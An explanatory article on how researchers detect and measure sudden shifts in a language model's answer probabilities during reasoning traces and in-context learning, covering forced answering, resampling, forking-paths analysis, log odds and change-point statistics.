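# Sudden shifts in answer probabilities during reasoning and in-context learning

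## What is a sudden shift in an answer's probability?

A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and at each point there is some probability that the text will end on a particular answer. This probability can stay almost level for a long stretch, then change sharply at one word, one sentence or one more example in the prompt. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) records such a change in GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The question required knowing which American actress was born on 19 June 1972. At first, the model's possible continuations were split among several names, and the correct one, Robin Tunney, was the most common. After the model wrote the wrong name, "Mia Sara", nearly every continuation ended with that answer.

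### Tokens, sampling and prompts

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the computation again on the longer text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes generation as nothing more than this loop. The loop never revises earlier tokens. The model can write a correction later, but the mistake stays in the text, and all later predictions depend on that text.

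The simplest way to pick a token is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one. Greedy decoding is deterministic, but *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that it maximises only the probability of the next token, so the text it produces may not be the most probable text overall. Sampling instead draws the token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. At one point in a physics answer that Bigelow and colleagues examined, the next token was "9" with probability 54% and "8" with probability 29%. Greedy decoding would pick "9" there in every run, while plain sampling would pick "8" in about three runs out of ten.

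A setting called the temperature, T, covers the ground between these two. Before applying softmax, the program divides each token's score z by T:

p(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

Here p(v) is the probability of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A temperature of one leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures concentrate them on the most likely tokens. At zero, as *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains, the program always selects the most likely token, which is greedy decoding. *DoubtLess* (2026) gives 0.6 as the recommended temperature for the Qwen3 models during reasoning. In the physics example, that setting would raise the odds of 9 over 8 from 1.9:1 to about 2.8:1. Samplers usually exclude unlikely tokens as well. The Qwen3 settings keep the 20 most probable tokens and then, among those, the smallest set that holds 95% of the probability.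 An answer's probability therefore depends on both the model and the sampling method. At the same word of the same text, the same model can have one chance of ending on answer A at temperature 1 and a different one at 0.6.

The prompt is the text a model receives before it writes anything. Many current models then write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before their final answer, and a pair of markers separates the two. A prefix is the prompt plus the part of the trace written so far. A trace of a thousand tokens has a thousand prefixes, and a given answer has a probability at each one.

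Prompts can also contain examples, such as twenty reviews with their ratings, followed by a review without a rating. If the examples change what the model predicts, this is called in-context learning. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, don't change, and the effect lasts only as long as the examples remain in the context. The term is also used more broadly. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between learning a task from a few examples and the more general fact that models predict tokens late in a text better than tokens near its beginning, and it measures the latter. From here on, the term means the effect of examples in a prompt.

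### When a shift counts as sudden

Write p_t(A) for the probability of answer A at prefix t. The shift at that prefix is the difference from the one before:

shift at t = p_t(A) − p_{t−1}(A)

The definition is the same for in-context learning, except that the number of examples n replaces t. Researchers obtain the probabilities by stopping the model and making it answer immediately, or by letting it continue many times and counting how often it gives each answer.

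Every token shifts an answer's probability a little, so a shift counts as sudden only if it is large compared with the changes around it. Suppose the probability goes from 10% to 90% over 400 tokens. If each token adds 0.2 percentage points, no shift is sudden. If one token adds 75 points and the other 399 together add five, the shift at that token is sudden. The new level also has to last for a while. Bigelow and colleagues look for positions where the probabilities before and after differ as a whole, which rules out a jump that reverses at the next token.

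Whether a shift looks sudden also depends on the spacing of the measurements. Someone who tests a prompt with 16 examples and then with 32 may see a sudden change in the answer's probability where testing every number in between would have shown a gradual one. Similarly, a jump at one sentence of a reasoning trace may have happened at a single token or gradually across the whole sentence.

A sudden shift must also be large compared with the measurement error, which can be considerable because each estimate may rest on a handful of continuations. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) follows a single trace of 67,117 characters that a reasoning model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, wrote for a mathematics problem with the answer 588. It estimates the model's chance of finishing with the correct answer at each line break, using sixteen fresh continuations. In the first quarter or so of the trace,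 where the model repeatedly set up, got wrong and corrected one calculation, the estimate swung between 0.62 (ten of sixteen continuations correct) and 1.00. If the true chance stayed at 0.62, all sixteen continuations would be correct less than once in a thousand tries, so a swing of that size between any two given line breaks is hard to attribute to luck. A dip from sixteen correct continuations to fifteen lowers the estimate by six percentage points and may be only sampling error.

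That trace also shows why uncertainty about the next token doesn't reliably indicate uncertainty about the answer. When the researchers picked ten positions by how uncertain the next token was, six fell in the later part of the trace, where every continuation led to 588. Several tokens were likely there because several wordings would have worked equally well.

### Log odds and the S-shaped curve

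Probabilities run from 0 to 1, which makes them an awkward scale for comparing changes. A rise from 50% to 51% and a rise from 0.1% to 1.1% are both one percentage point, yet the second multiplies the answer's probability by eleven. Statisticians often work with log odds instead. The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of all the alternatives together, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

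L = ln( p / (1 − p) )

At p = 50% the log odds are 0. They are negative for less likely answers and positive for more likely ones, with no limit in either direction. The way back from log odds to probability is the logistic function, or sigmoid, whose graph is a flattened S:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

Adding 4 to an answer's log odds, L, always multiplies the odds by e⁴, or about 55, but the effect on the probability depends on the starting point. An answer at L = −2 has odds of roughly 1 to 7 and a probability of 12%. Adding 4 brings it to L = 2 and a probability of 88%, which reverses the model's usual answer. An answer at L = −8 has odds of about 1 to 3,000 and a probability of 0.03%. The same addition brings it to L = −4 and a probability of 1.8%, a change that someone watching the model's answers would hardly notice.

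Equal steps in log odds therefore give very unequal steps in probability:

| Log odds | Probability | Change from the previous row (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.03% | – |
| −6 | 0.25% | 0.2 |
| −4 | 1.8% | 1.6 |
| −2 | 12% | 10 |
| 0 | 50% | 38 |
| 2 | 88% | 38 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 10 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 1.6 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.2 |

A steady change inside a model can look sudden from outside. If each row stood for one more batch of examples in a prompt, every batch would move the log odds by exactly 2, but the first three would seem to do almost nothing, the next two would seem to change the model's behaviour dramatically, and the rest would seem unnecessary.

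Something close to this happens in practice. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, prompts with up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers in the style of a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. The probability that the model answered the next question in that style rose slowly, then fast, then levelled off, and the rise was typically steepest near 50%. The curves match the table only approximately, because in the equation that best describes them each further example adds a little less to the log odds than the one before.

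The S-shaped curve doesn't fully explain sudden shifts, though. Its slope is p(1 − p), which never exceeds one quarter, so the curve can flatten changes near 0% and 100% but cannot make the probability jump while the log odds stay level. Going from 12% to 88% takes a change of 4 units in log odds, whether it happens over forty tokens or at one. When the whole change happens at a single token, as it nearly did with the wrong actress, the log odds themselves have jumped, and something other than the curve must have caused that.

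Whether a shift counts as sudden depends on the scale as well as on what the shift is compared with, because the same shift can be abrupt in probability and gradual in log odds. A large jump in log odds can also leave the probability of a rare answer close to zero.

### Changes during training and with model size

Machine-learning researchers have spent longer studying another kind of abrupt change, in which a model acquires an ability within a short period of its training. The standard example comes from Olsson and colleagues, who studied induction heads in 34 models over the course of training. Induction heads are components that find a previous occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. Once "Mrs Dursley" has appeared, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". The researchers measured how much a model's predictions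 improve with more earlier text by subtracting its prediction error at the 500th token from its error at the 50th. Early in training, this difference was below 0.15 nats (a unit of information based on natural logarithms). Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it rose to about 0.4 and stayed there, and induction heads formed in the same window. Single-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, did not show this rise until the researchers changed the architecture so that they could.

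The model's weights changed throughout that process, whereas in the sudden shifts discussed here the weights are fixed and only the text in the model's context grows. The two are easy to confuse because the 2022 study is also about in-context learning. It identifies when in training models became able to use their context, but it doesn't show how abruptly a trained model's answer shifts when its prompt gains a fortieth example.

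Research on training offers a parallel to the S-shaped curve. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, cites experiments in which many components gradually developed induction-like behaviour and only their combined effect was sharp. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), however, derives a true discontinuity in a simplified setting for the standard form of attention, the operation through which a model draws on earlier tokens. The error drops abruptly once the training set reaches a size of about 300. A simpler, linear form of attention has a milder transition.

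Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes tasks, including multi-step reasoning, on which small models perform at chance and models above a certain size do far better. It also reports a 2023 objection by Schaeffer and colleagues that many benchmarks count answers only as right or wrong, so the number of right answers can jump while the probability of the right answer rises gradually. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains more generally that a smooth rise in an underlying score can produce a sudden jump in the results if a test records only whether the score exceeds a threshold.

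The objection explains only some cases. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced right-or-wrong scoring on two multiple-choice benchmarks with continuous measures, including the probability of the correct choice, and still found that performance began to improve only once a model's training error fell below a certain level. Barez and colleagues drew on a wider set of studies and also concluded that the objection holds in some cases but not others.

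The problem with thresholds also arises within a single text. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model must answer with a single token, and a researcher records only the answer that greedy decoding gives. The recorded answer changes when the probability of one answer rises from 49% to 51%, but stays the same when it rises from 55% to 99%.

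## How is the probability of an answer measured partway through a reasoning trace?

Researchers measure the probability of an answer partway through a reasoning trace in two ways. They can stop the model and make it answer at once, and the probability it then gives to an answer is called the forced answer probability. They can also let the model finish the trace many times from the same point, and the share of continuations that end in that answer is called the resampled answer probability. The two can differ widely for the same partial trace.

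### Forced answering

Forced answering grew out of research on whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models write some of their reasoning after the conclusion is already certain. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model questions from eight multiple-choice tests and collected 100 reasoning samples per question. They cut each sample off before the first sentence and after every sentence. After each cut they added a user message, "Given all of the above, what's the single, most likely answer?", and the opening words of the reply, so the model only had to supply a letter. They then recorded the probability of each letter. If the answer after one sentence matched the answer after the whole sample, the later sentences probably hadn't affected it much.

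Those samples averaged four sentences, so a typical one gave five measurements. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Probe*, also followed a model's confidence in its answer from one reasoning step to the next. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, applied the method to recent reasoning models, which write much longer traces and mark where the reasoning ends. Their procedure has four steps:

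1. Let the model write a complete reasoning trace, and split it into sentences R_1, R_2, …, R_n.
2. Take the prompt C and the first i sentences, and add the marker that ends the reasoning.
3. Add an answer phrase P, which is the beginning of an answer in the required format.
4. Let the model complete the answer, and record it as A_i.

In symbols:

C + R_1 R_2 … R_i + end-of-reasoning marker + P → A_i

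Repeating steps 2 to 4 for every i from 0 to n gives an answer trajectory, A_0, A_1, …, A_n, where A_0 is the answer without any reasoning.

The answer phrase depends on the task. For multiple-choice questions, Datta and colleagues ask for the answer in the JSON data format, and their phrase ends with the quotation mark before the letter. The next token should be A, B, C or D, and they record whichever of the four has the highest probability. For numerical questions, the phrase opens the LaTeX command that draws a box around a final answer. When the model has to choose a software tool, the phrase opens a tool call and stops just before the tool's name.

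Suppose the trajectory for a trace of six sentences is C, C, B, C, D, D, D. The answer changes three times, and the last change comes at the fourth sentence. The B lasts only one sentence before C returns, which Datta and colleagues call a transient flip. They remove such flips with a rule that accepts a new answer only once it has held for k sentences in a row. With k = 2, the B disappears and the change to D registers at the fifth sentence, one sentence late. The rule uses only the current and earlier sentences, so it works while a model is still writing.

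Researchers use these trajectories to identify when an answer is settled, but they define "settled" differently. Datta and colleagues look for the last change of answer, whether the final answer is right or wrong. *Drop the Act* (2026) looks for the point at which forced answering can already extract the correct answer, and counts everything after that as performative. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether the model would answer correctly if it had to stop at a given point from whether its answer stays correct at every later point. If the forced answers are wrong, right, wrong, right, right, the correct answer is available at the second answer but stable only from the fourth.

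A researcher can also record the probability of each answer and not just the most likely one. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, cut each trace at every tenth of its length in tokens, made the model stop reasoning and read off the probabilities for the very next token:

p_d(y) = p(y | x, r_d)

Here x is the question, r_d is the first d per cent of the trace, and y is one of the answer letters. Measuring at every 10 per cent, starting with no reasoning, gives eleven measurements per trace, so traces of different lengths are easy to compare. But this cannot locate a jump precisely, because the measurements are 200 tokens apart in a 2,000-token trace. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) measures after every step and defines the commitment boundary as the sentence with the largest rise in confidence.

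### Resampling

Resampling lets the model go on reasoning from the prefix. Bigelow and colleagues developed a detailed version, Forking Paths Analysis, to find single tokens that change where a text ends up. It has three stages:

1. The model writes one complete response, the base path. At every position t, the program also records the probabilities of the other tokens the model could have written there.
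2. At each position, the program considers up to ten tokens that each have a probability of at least 5%. It puts each token w at the end of the text so far and has the model continue 30 times.
3. A second language model reads every completed text and extracts its final answer.

The results go into two distributions. The first describes what happens if the model writes a particular token w at position t:

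o_{t,w} = Σ_s p(s | x_{<t}, w) · R(s)

In this formula, x_{<t} is the prompt and the base path before position t, and s is a continuation. R(s) is a list with a 1 for the answer that the continuation reached and a 0 for every other answer. The second distribution averages over the tokens that could come next, according to their probabilities:

o_t = Σ_w p(w | x_{<t}) · o_{t,w}

The outcome distribution at position t gives the probability of each final answer, averaged over the possible next tokens and weighted by how likely each token is. Suppose the next token has a 70% chance of being "so" and a 30% chance of being "but". If 90% of the continuations after "so" end in answer A, but only 20% of those after "but" do, the probability of A at this position is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%. Bigelow and colleagues also keep the separate values for each token, because the average alone doesn't show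 how much the answer depends on which token comes next.

The first formula is exact if s runs over every possible continuation, but the analysis uses only 30 samples. The model already produces likely continuations more often, so weighting the samples by their probability gives those continuations extra influence. The weighting also favours short continuations, because each further token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one. A plain count of the answers would avoid both effects.

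Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, use a plain count. They study mostly competition mathematics, where each question has a known correct answer, y*. The potential of a prefix is the probability that the model ends on that answer if it continues from there:

potential(t) = P(y = y* | x, c_{<t})

Here x is the question, c_{<t} is the trace before position t, and y is the final answer of a continuation. Nobody can compute this probability exactly, because there are far too many possible continuations. Bachmann and colleagues therefore draw N of them and take the share that end correctly:

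potential_N(t) = (continuations ending in y*) / N

They set N to 128 and sample at a temperature of 0.6. They limit the prefix and continuation to a combined 32,000 tokens so that later prefixes don't benefit from a longer total allowance.

Stability has the same formula, but counts the continuations that end in the trace's own final answer, right or wrong. Potential and stability are identical if the trace ends correctly, but can move in opposite directions if it doesn't. In the example with the two actresses, potential would fall towards zero when the model writes "Mia Sara", and stability would rise towards one. Stability can also be measured for questions without a known correct answer.

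Potential and stability each correspond to one entry in the outcome distribution, so either can stay the same while the rest of the distribution changes a lot. For example, the potential could stay at 20% while the other 80%, at first spread across eight wrong answers, moves to just one of them. The model would then be much more likely to give that wrong answer.

The average potential also depends on which traces a researcher includes. Bachmann and colleagues prove that among traces that end correctly, the average potential can never fall from one token to the next. To see why, suppose A is the correct answer in the example with "so" and "but". Of all the traces that end in A, 91% contain "so" at that position (0.63 out of 0.69), because "so" leads to A more often. The average potential in this group rises from 69% before the token to 84% after it, whereas across all traces it stays at 69%.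 An upward average slope among successful traces is therefore partly a result of selecting them. The potential in an individual successful trace can still fall sharply and recover.

### A calculation on which the measures disagree

Suppose a model has to work out 37 × 48, which is 1,776. If it has to answer before doing any calculation, it gets the answer right 10% of the time. If it can write out the calculation first, it gets the answer right 95% of the time. The figures in this example are invented:

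| Last sentence in the trace | Forced answer probability of 1,776 | Resampled answer probability of 1,776 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 95% |
| "I'll take 40 × 48 and subtract 3 × 48." | 12% | 95% |
| "40 × 48 = 1,920 and 3 × 48 = 144." | 20% | 97% |
| "1,920 − 144 = 1,776." | 99% | 99% |

The last sentence raises the forced answer probability by 79 percentage points and the resampled probability by two. The difference is smaller in odds but still large, since the sentence multiplies the forced odds by about 400 and the resampled odds by about three.

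Both measurements are correct. Before the calculation, the model cannot reliably give the product immediately, so the forced answer probability is low. But it nearly always gets the calculation right when it can write it out, so the resampled probability is high from the start. The final sentence lets the model give the answer immediately, but doesn't make it much more likely to reach that answer eventually. There is therefore a sudden shift in the forced answer probability and almost none in the resampled probability.

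The model may still need the calculation even though the resampled curve is nearly flat. Bachmann and colleagues make this point about potential, using the example of a long multiplication that a model may do reliably but still need to do. *Thought Anchors* (2025) describes a corresponding problem with forced answering. If the final answer requires a sentence that the model always writes late in the trace, forced answers will be poor at every point before that sentence, so they cannot show which of the earlier steps were important.

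 Forced answers will then be poor at every point before that sentence, so they cannot show which of the earlier steps were important.

The resampled probability can also change more than the forced answer probability. Suppose the second sentence contains the error "3 × 48 = 154". The forced answer probability for 1,776 might drop only from 12% to 5%, because the model could rarely give the product at that point even without the error. If the model corrects the error in only two out of five continuations, the resampled probability drops from 95% to 40%.

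Ballon and colleagues found a large gap between immediate and later answers in a related experiment. They took traces that had led one model to a wrong answer and gave part of each to another, usually stronger, model, which either had to answer at once or could finish reasoning first. Given the first fifth of a trace from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the second model was right in 21–34% of cases when it answered at once and 43–68% when it reasoned further, depending on the pair of models.

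On other tasks the two measures agree more often. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares the answer a forecasting model gives straight after the prompt with the answer it most often gives after reasoning freely. The study calls forced answering a near-exact proxy for the model's committed answer and confidence, but the two answers match on only 67% of the test questions, and on 56% of those in a set labelled as from the first quarter of 2026.

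Neither measure shows what happens inside the model. *Drop the Act* separates the question of whether a model keeps writing after its answer is recoverable from the question of whether the visible steps caused the computation that produced that answer. Forced answering addresses only the first question.

### Cost

Forced answering takes much less compute. If the answer is a single token, the model generates only one token per measurement, although it also has to process the trace up to that point. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports a 50- to 70-fold saving over full reasoning.

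For resampling, Bachmann and colleagues estimate the total number of generated tokens as:

total ≈ N × K × T / 2

Sampling N continuations from each of K prefixes of a T-token trace generates about NKT/2 tokens. The total is divided by two because continuations from early prefixes are long and those from late prefixes are short. For a trace of 10,000 tokens, 128 continuations at each of 15 prefixes take 9.6 million tokens. Bachmann and colleagues used 15 prefixes for their statistics and about 50 for most of their graphs, which would raise the total to 32 million. The continuations from one prefix can share the computation for that prefix and run in parallel, which saves time but doesn't reduce the number of tokens.

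Forking Paths Analysis measures answer probabilities at every token, so it is practical only for fairly short texts. Bigelow and colleagues needed about a million tokens per base path, which cost about two dollars with GPT-3.5, and they limited themselves to 30 questions for each of seven tasks.

### How forced answering can mislead

The answer phrase pushes the model to answer even when it would otherwise have kept calculating, so one letter may be much more probable than the others partly because of the phrase. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* uses the same cue at every point and excludes any continuation in which the model resumes its reasoning instead of answering. This prevents a resumed calculation from being counted as an immediate answer, but it also leaves out the cases in which the model was least ready to answer.

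Ballon and colleagues track the probability that goes to tokens other than the answer letters. This matters because an answer's probability can rise without the answer becoming more likely relative to the others. Suppose A has 30%, B 15%, C 10% and D 5%, and the remaining 40% goes to other tokens. Later, A has 48%, B 24%, C 16% and D 8%, and only 4% goes to other tokens. A's probability has risen by 18 points because the model has become more likely to give a letter, but A is still twice as likely as B.

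Formatting can distort the result too. Qwen3-8B, one of the models that Ballon and colleagues tested, used the LaTeX command for a boxed answer in 27% of its traces. This made the model more likely to choose "A" when the researchers asked for a single letter, and its accuracy fell over the last 10% of the trace. Someone who looked only at the forced answers might have concluded that the last part of the reasoning had changed the model's answer. The study's general patterns held when the researchers varied the instruction to stop reasoning.

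Longer answers cause another problem, because different answers can begin with the same token. If the model writes numbers digit by digit, the probability of "1" covers both 1,776 and the intermediate result 1,920. Datta and colleagues avoid this by using only numerical questions whose correct answer is a single token, which excludes many ordinary calculations. A researcher can instead multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer:

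p(answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × …

This separates 1,776 from 1,920, but it also separates "1,776" from "1776", so the researcher has to add up the probabilities of the different ways of writing the same answer.

For search queries, which can have many equivalent wordings, Datta and colleagues let the model write the whole query. They convert each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and treat two queries as the same answer if their similarity is at least 0.9. But they compare only queries from neighbouring points in the trace, so a series of small rewordings could change the query's meaning a lot without being counted as a change.

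Recording only the most likely answer leaves out changes in the probabilities of the others. If A stays at 50% while B falls from 40% to 5% and C rises from 10% to 45%, the recorded answer is A throughout, even though the second most likely answer has changed from B to C. Recording all the probabilities would show this change, and for multiple-choice questions it requires no extra computation, since the model computes the probabilities of all the letters in the same step.

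## How can a real jump be told from sampling noise?

A resampled answer probability is estimated from a limited number of continuations, so it varies between positions even when the model's true probability stays the same. A jump counts as real only if it is larger than this noise can explain, and it should appear again when researchers draw new continuations.

### The size of the error

If each of N independent continuations has a probability p of ending in answer A, the standard error of the measured share is:

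SE = √( p(1 − p) / N )

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true probability. Two neighbouring positions each have their own error, so the standard error of the difference between them is larger by a factor of √2. At a true probability of 50%, the errors in percentage points are:

| Continuations per position | Error at one position | Error of the difference between neighbours |
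|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 | 12.9 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many continuations. The error is smaller when an answer is very likely or very unlikely. With 30 continuations at a single position and a true probability of 10%, the standard error is 5.5 percentage points.

Forking Paths Analysis draws 30 continuations for each likely next token, which reduces sampling noise when several tokens are likely. In the earlier example, the next token is "so" with probability 70% and "but" with probability 30%, and 90% of continuations after "so" and 20% after "but" end in A. Counting the share that end in A in each group, then averaging the two shares by token probability, gives a standard error of √(0.7² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 30 + 0.3² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 30), or 4.4 points. Sixty continuations drawn without fixing the first token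 would give 6.0 points, because the split between "so" and "but" would also vary by chance. This advantage disappears when one token has nearly all the probability. The original method also weights continuations by their own probability, which adds noise.

### Searching for the largest difference

With 30 continuations per position, a difference of 26 points between two positions chosen in advance is twice its standard error. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in twenty. But researchers usually don't choose the positions in advance. If a text has 300 positions and the true probability is 50% at all of them, about 15 of the 299 differences between neighbours will still be that large, and the largest will typically be around 40 points. Reporting only the largest difference would therefore make sampling noise look like a real jump.

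Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this problem in mathematics solutions by small Qwen3 models. After every step, they drew 50 continuations and counted how many ended in the trace's own final answer. When the probability of that answer is 50%, comparing two neighbouring steps detects a difference of 28 percentage points only 80% of the time. Detecting a 10-point difference equally often would take about 392 continuations per step.

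They then simulated flat series with the lengths and levels of real traces, and tested every pair of neighbouring values for a change of more than 10 points. At the usual 5% threshold, the test found at least one false jump in 14–25% of the series. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for running many tests, reduced this to 0.2% or less. But the corrected test found at most 5% of real 20-point jumps and a third of real 30-point jumps.

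Selecting steps with large changes also exaggerates the size of those changes, because chance tends to have added to them. Du and colleagues randomly split the 50 continuations at each point of the real traces into two halves. They used one half to select steps by pairwise comparison and the other to measure them again. Only 10–36% of the selected steps passed the second time, and the changes shrank to 15–59% of their original size.

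### The change-point model in Forking Paths Analysis

Change-point detection searches for positions where a series changes its level or slope. It compares the values before a position with those after it, so it can use far more data than a comparison of two neighbouring values.

An outcome distribution contains a separate series for every answer, and there was little software for finding several change points in many series at once. Bigelow and colleagues therefore reduced the distribution to its distance from the start of the text:

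y_t = √( Σ_k (o_t(k) − o_0(k))² )

Here o_t(k) is the probability of answer k at position t, and o_0(k) is its probability at the start. If two answers start at 50% each and later have 90% and 10%, the distance rises from 0 to 0.57. Using only this distance can hide a jump, because if the probabilities then switch to 10% and 90%, the more likely answer changes but the distance remains 0.57.

The change-point model divides the series into segments and fits a straight line to each:

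y_t = β_i t + δ_i + noise

Each segment i has its own slope, β_i, and level, δ_i. The slope allows for slow drift within a segment, so a steady rise doesn't have to count as a series of jumps. The program BEAST draws many possible divisions of the series into segments, with more plausible divisions drawn more often. The share of draws with a boundary at position t estimates the probability of a change there, and the share with m change points in total estimates the probability of that number.

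Bigelow and colleagues accept that a text has at least one change point if:

p(m ≥ 1 | y) / p(m = 0 | y) > 9

The threshold requires at least one change to be more than nine times as probable as none, which means a probability above 90%. The paper calls this ratio a Bayes factor, but the two are equal only if "no change" and "at least one change" have equal prior probability. If every number of changes from zero to nine were equally probable at the start, the ratio would already be 9 before any data, and even slight evidence for a change would push it past the threshold.

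BEAST produced many false positives for texts whose outcome distribution hardly changed. It rescales each series, which can make tiny fluctuations look like large changes. In response, Bigelow and colleagues tuned the model's noise setting by hand and added a little random noise to the series. They also chose this measure of distance over two others because its results best matched their own judgement of where the changes were. These choices may be reasonable, but they make the number of change points depend partly on what the researchers expected a change to look like.

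Using 10 to 20 continuations per token gave about as many change points as using the full 30. But the smaller samples were subsets of those 30, so they shared some of the same noise. Agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent samples would be.

### Pooling neighbouring positions

Du and colleagues use a different algorithm, PELT (short for "pruned exact linear time"), and treat the probability as constant within each segment. They first calculate how badly a single probability fits all the continuations in a segment:

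cost = −[ K ln(K/N) + (N − K) ln(1 − K/N) ]

N is the number of continuations in the whole segment, and K is the number of those that end in the chosen answer. PELT finds the division that minimizes the total cost plus a fixed penalty for each boundary. Without the penalty, the algorithm would divide the series wherever it could, because extra boundaries always allow a closer fit.

Suppose the measured share goes from 50% to 65%, with 50 continuations per position and a penalty of 6. With two positions on each side, a boundary lowers the cost by 2.3, less than the penalty, so the algorithm rejects it. With ten positions on each side, it lowers the cost by 11.6, so the algorithm accepts it. The jump is the same size, but twenty positions provide more evidence for it than four.

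For each combination of model and dataset, Du and colleagues simulated 1,000 flat series and chose the smallest penalty that produced a false boundary in at most 2% of them. Longer traces needed larger penalties because they had more chances to produce a false boundary.

Each boundary then had to meet two further requirements. The probability that the change exceeded 10 percentage points had to be at least 95%, and the data had to narrow the change's location to a single step. Of 17,310 detected boundaries, 10,061 met the first requirement and 7,563 met both. In the simulations, the full procedure found 73–77% of real 20-point jumps and marked a step in fewer than one in 2,000 flat series. In the split-half test on real traces, 97–99% of the selected steps passed again, at 93–98% of their original size.

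### What *Forking Fast* found

Even a good change-point method does not determine whether small fluctuations in an outcome distribution are noise or real reactions to individual tokens. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Forking Fast* by drawing far more continuations. They used 100 multiple-choice questions from tinyMMLU, a general-knowledge test. They tested two models with 8 billion parameters each, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is an ordinary chat model, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which writes long reasoning traces.

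They analysed one base path per question, at every token for Llama and every sentence for DeepSeek. They drew 200 continuations for each likely next token, and for two of the questions they drew 1,000. The 100-question dataset came to 1.77 billion tokens.

To compare two outcome distributions, p and q, they used the total variation distance:

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σ_k |p_k − q_k|

The total variation distance between two distributions is the amount of probability that would have to move between answers to turn one distribution into the other. If A falls from 60% to 45% and B rises by the same amount, the distance is 0.15.

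The researchers divided the 1,000 continuations into separate, equal groups and measured the distance between the groups' estimates at each position. The distance fell roughly as 1/√S, where S is the number of continuations in a group. The measured slope on logarithmic axes was −0.49, compared with the −0.5 expected from this rule. The slopes for the full dataset were also close to −0.5. Llama's was about −0.48, and DeepSeek's is given as −0.484 in the main text and −0.458 in the appendix.

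This result alone tells us little about language models, since estimates from independent samples of any fixed distribution become more accurate at that rate. The shape of the curves at 1,000 continuations is more informative. They were smooth or drifted slowly at almost every position, with sharp changes at a few forking points. If each token had pushed the probabilities up or down by several points, those movements would have remained after the sampling noise shrank. Most of the jaggedness in small samples from these texts was therefore noise.

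### Smoothing small samples

Because the true curve is mostly smooth, continuations from neighbouring positions can help estimate the same probability. *Forking Fast* does this in three stages:

1. PELT divides the base path into segments, using a version of the cost above that covers all the answers.
2. Within each segment, the program combines the answer counts from neighbouring positions and gives nearer positions more weight. It never combines counts across a boundary.
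3. Cross-validation chooses the penalty, the type of cost and the width of the smoothing. With 20 continuations, for example, the program fits the model to 16 and checks how well it predicts the other four, then repeats this until each group of four has served as the check.

The researchers compared the smoothed estimates with those from 200 continuations and calculated how many unsmoothed continuations would have given the same accuracy. The table shows that number as a multiple of the continuations actually used:

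| Continuations per next token | Llama, every token | Llama, every fourth token | DeepSeek, every sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 30 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

With sampling at every fourth token, smoothed estimates from 30 continuations were about as accurate as unsmoothed estimates from 100. Smoothing helped little at 100 continuations because little noise was left to remove. *Forking Fast* estimates that the method needs about 15 times less sampling within segments, and about 4 times less if it must still locate forking points accurately.

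These averages mostly describe the flat parts of the curves. Smoothing across the whole text, without segments, kept 93–96% of the average improvement but blurred the forks. In one DeepSeek example, the error rose from 0.009 to 0.272. A method can therefore score well on average while missing the sudden shifts it is supposed to find.

Smoothing helped near forks when any change of at least 0.10 in total variation distance counted as a fork. It gave no clear advantage at a threshold of 0.15, and at 0.20, which 21 questions reached, it was slightly worse than the raw data. This may be because misplacing a boundary by only one or two tokens mixes continuations from before and after the jump, which causes more error when the jump is large.

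Measuring too few positions caused more serious errors. With 30 continuations, the error within ten tokens of a fork was 0.067 when the researchers measured every fourth token, 0.094 at every eighth and 0.159 at every sixteenth. Wider spacing hardly increased this error further, because the analysis had already effectively missed the fork. With raw data and a fixed budget, wider spacing reduced the overall average error, so a researcher who looked only at that average could choose a spacing that hides the jumps.

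The method also understates its uncertainty. Its 90% credible intervals contained the true value only 48–64% of the time on the questions used to develop the method. The researchers recommend using the estimates without the intervals.

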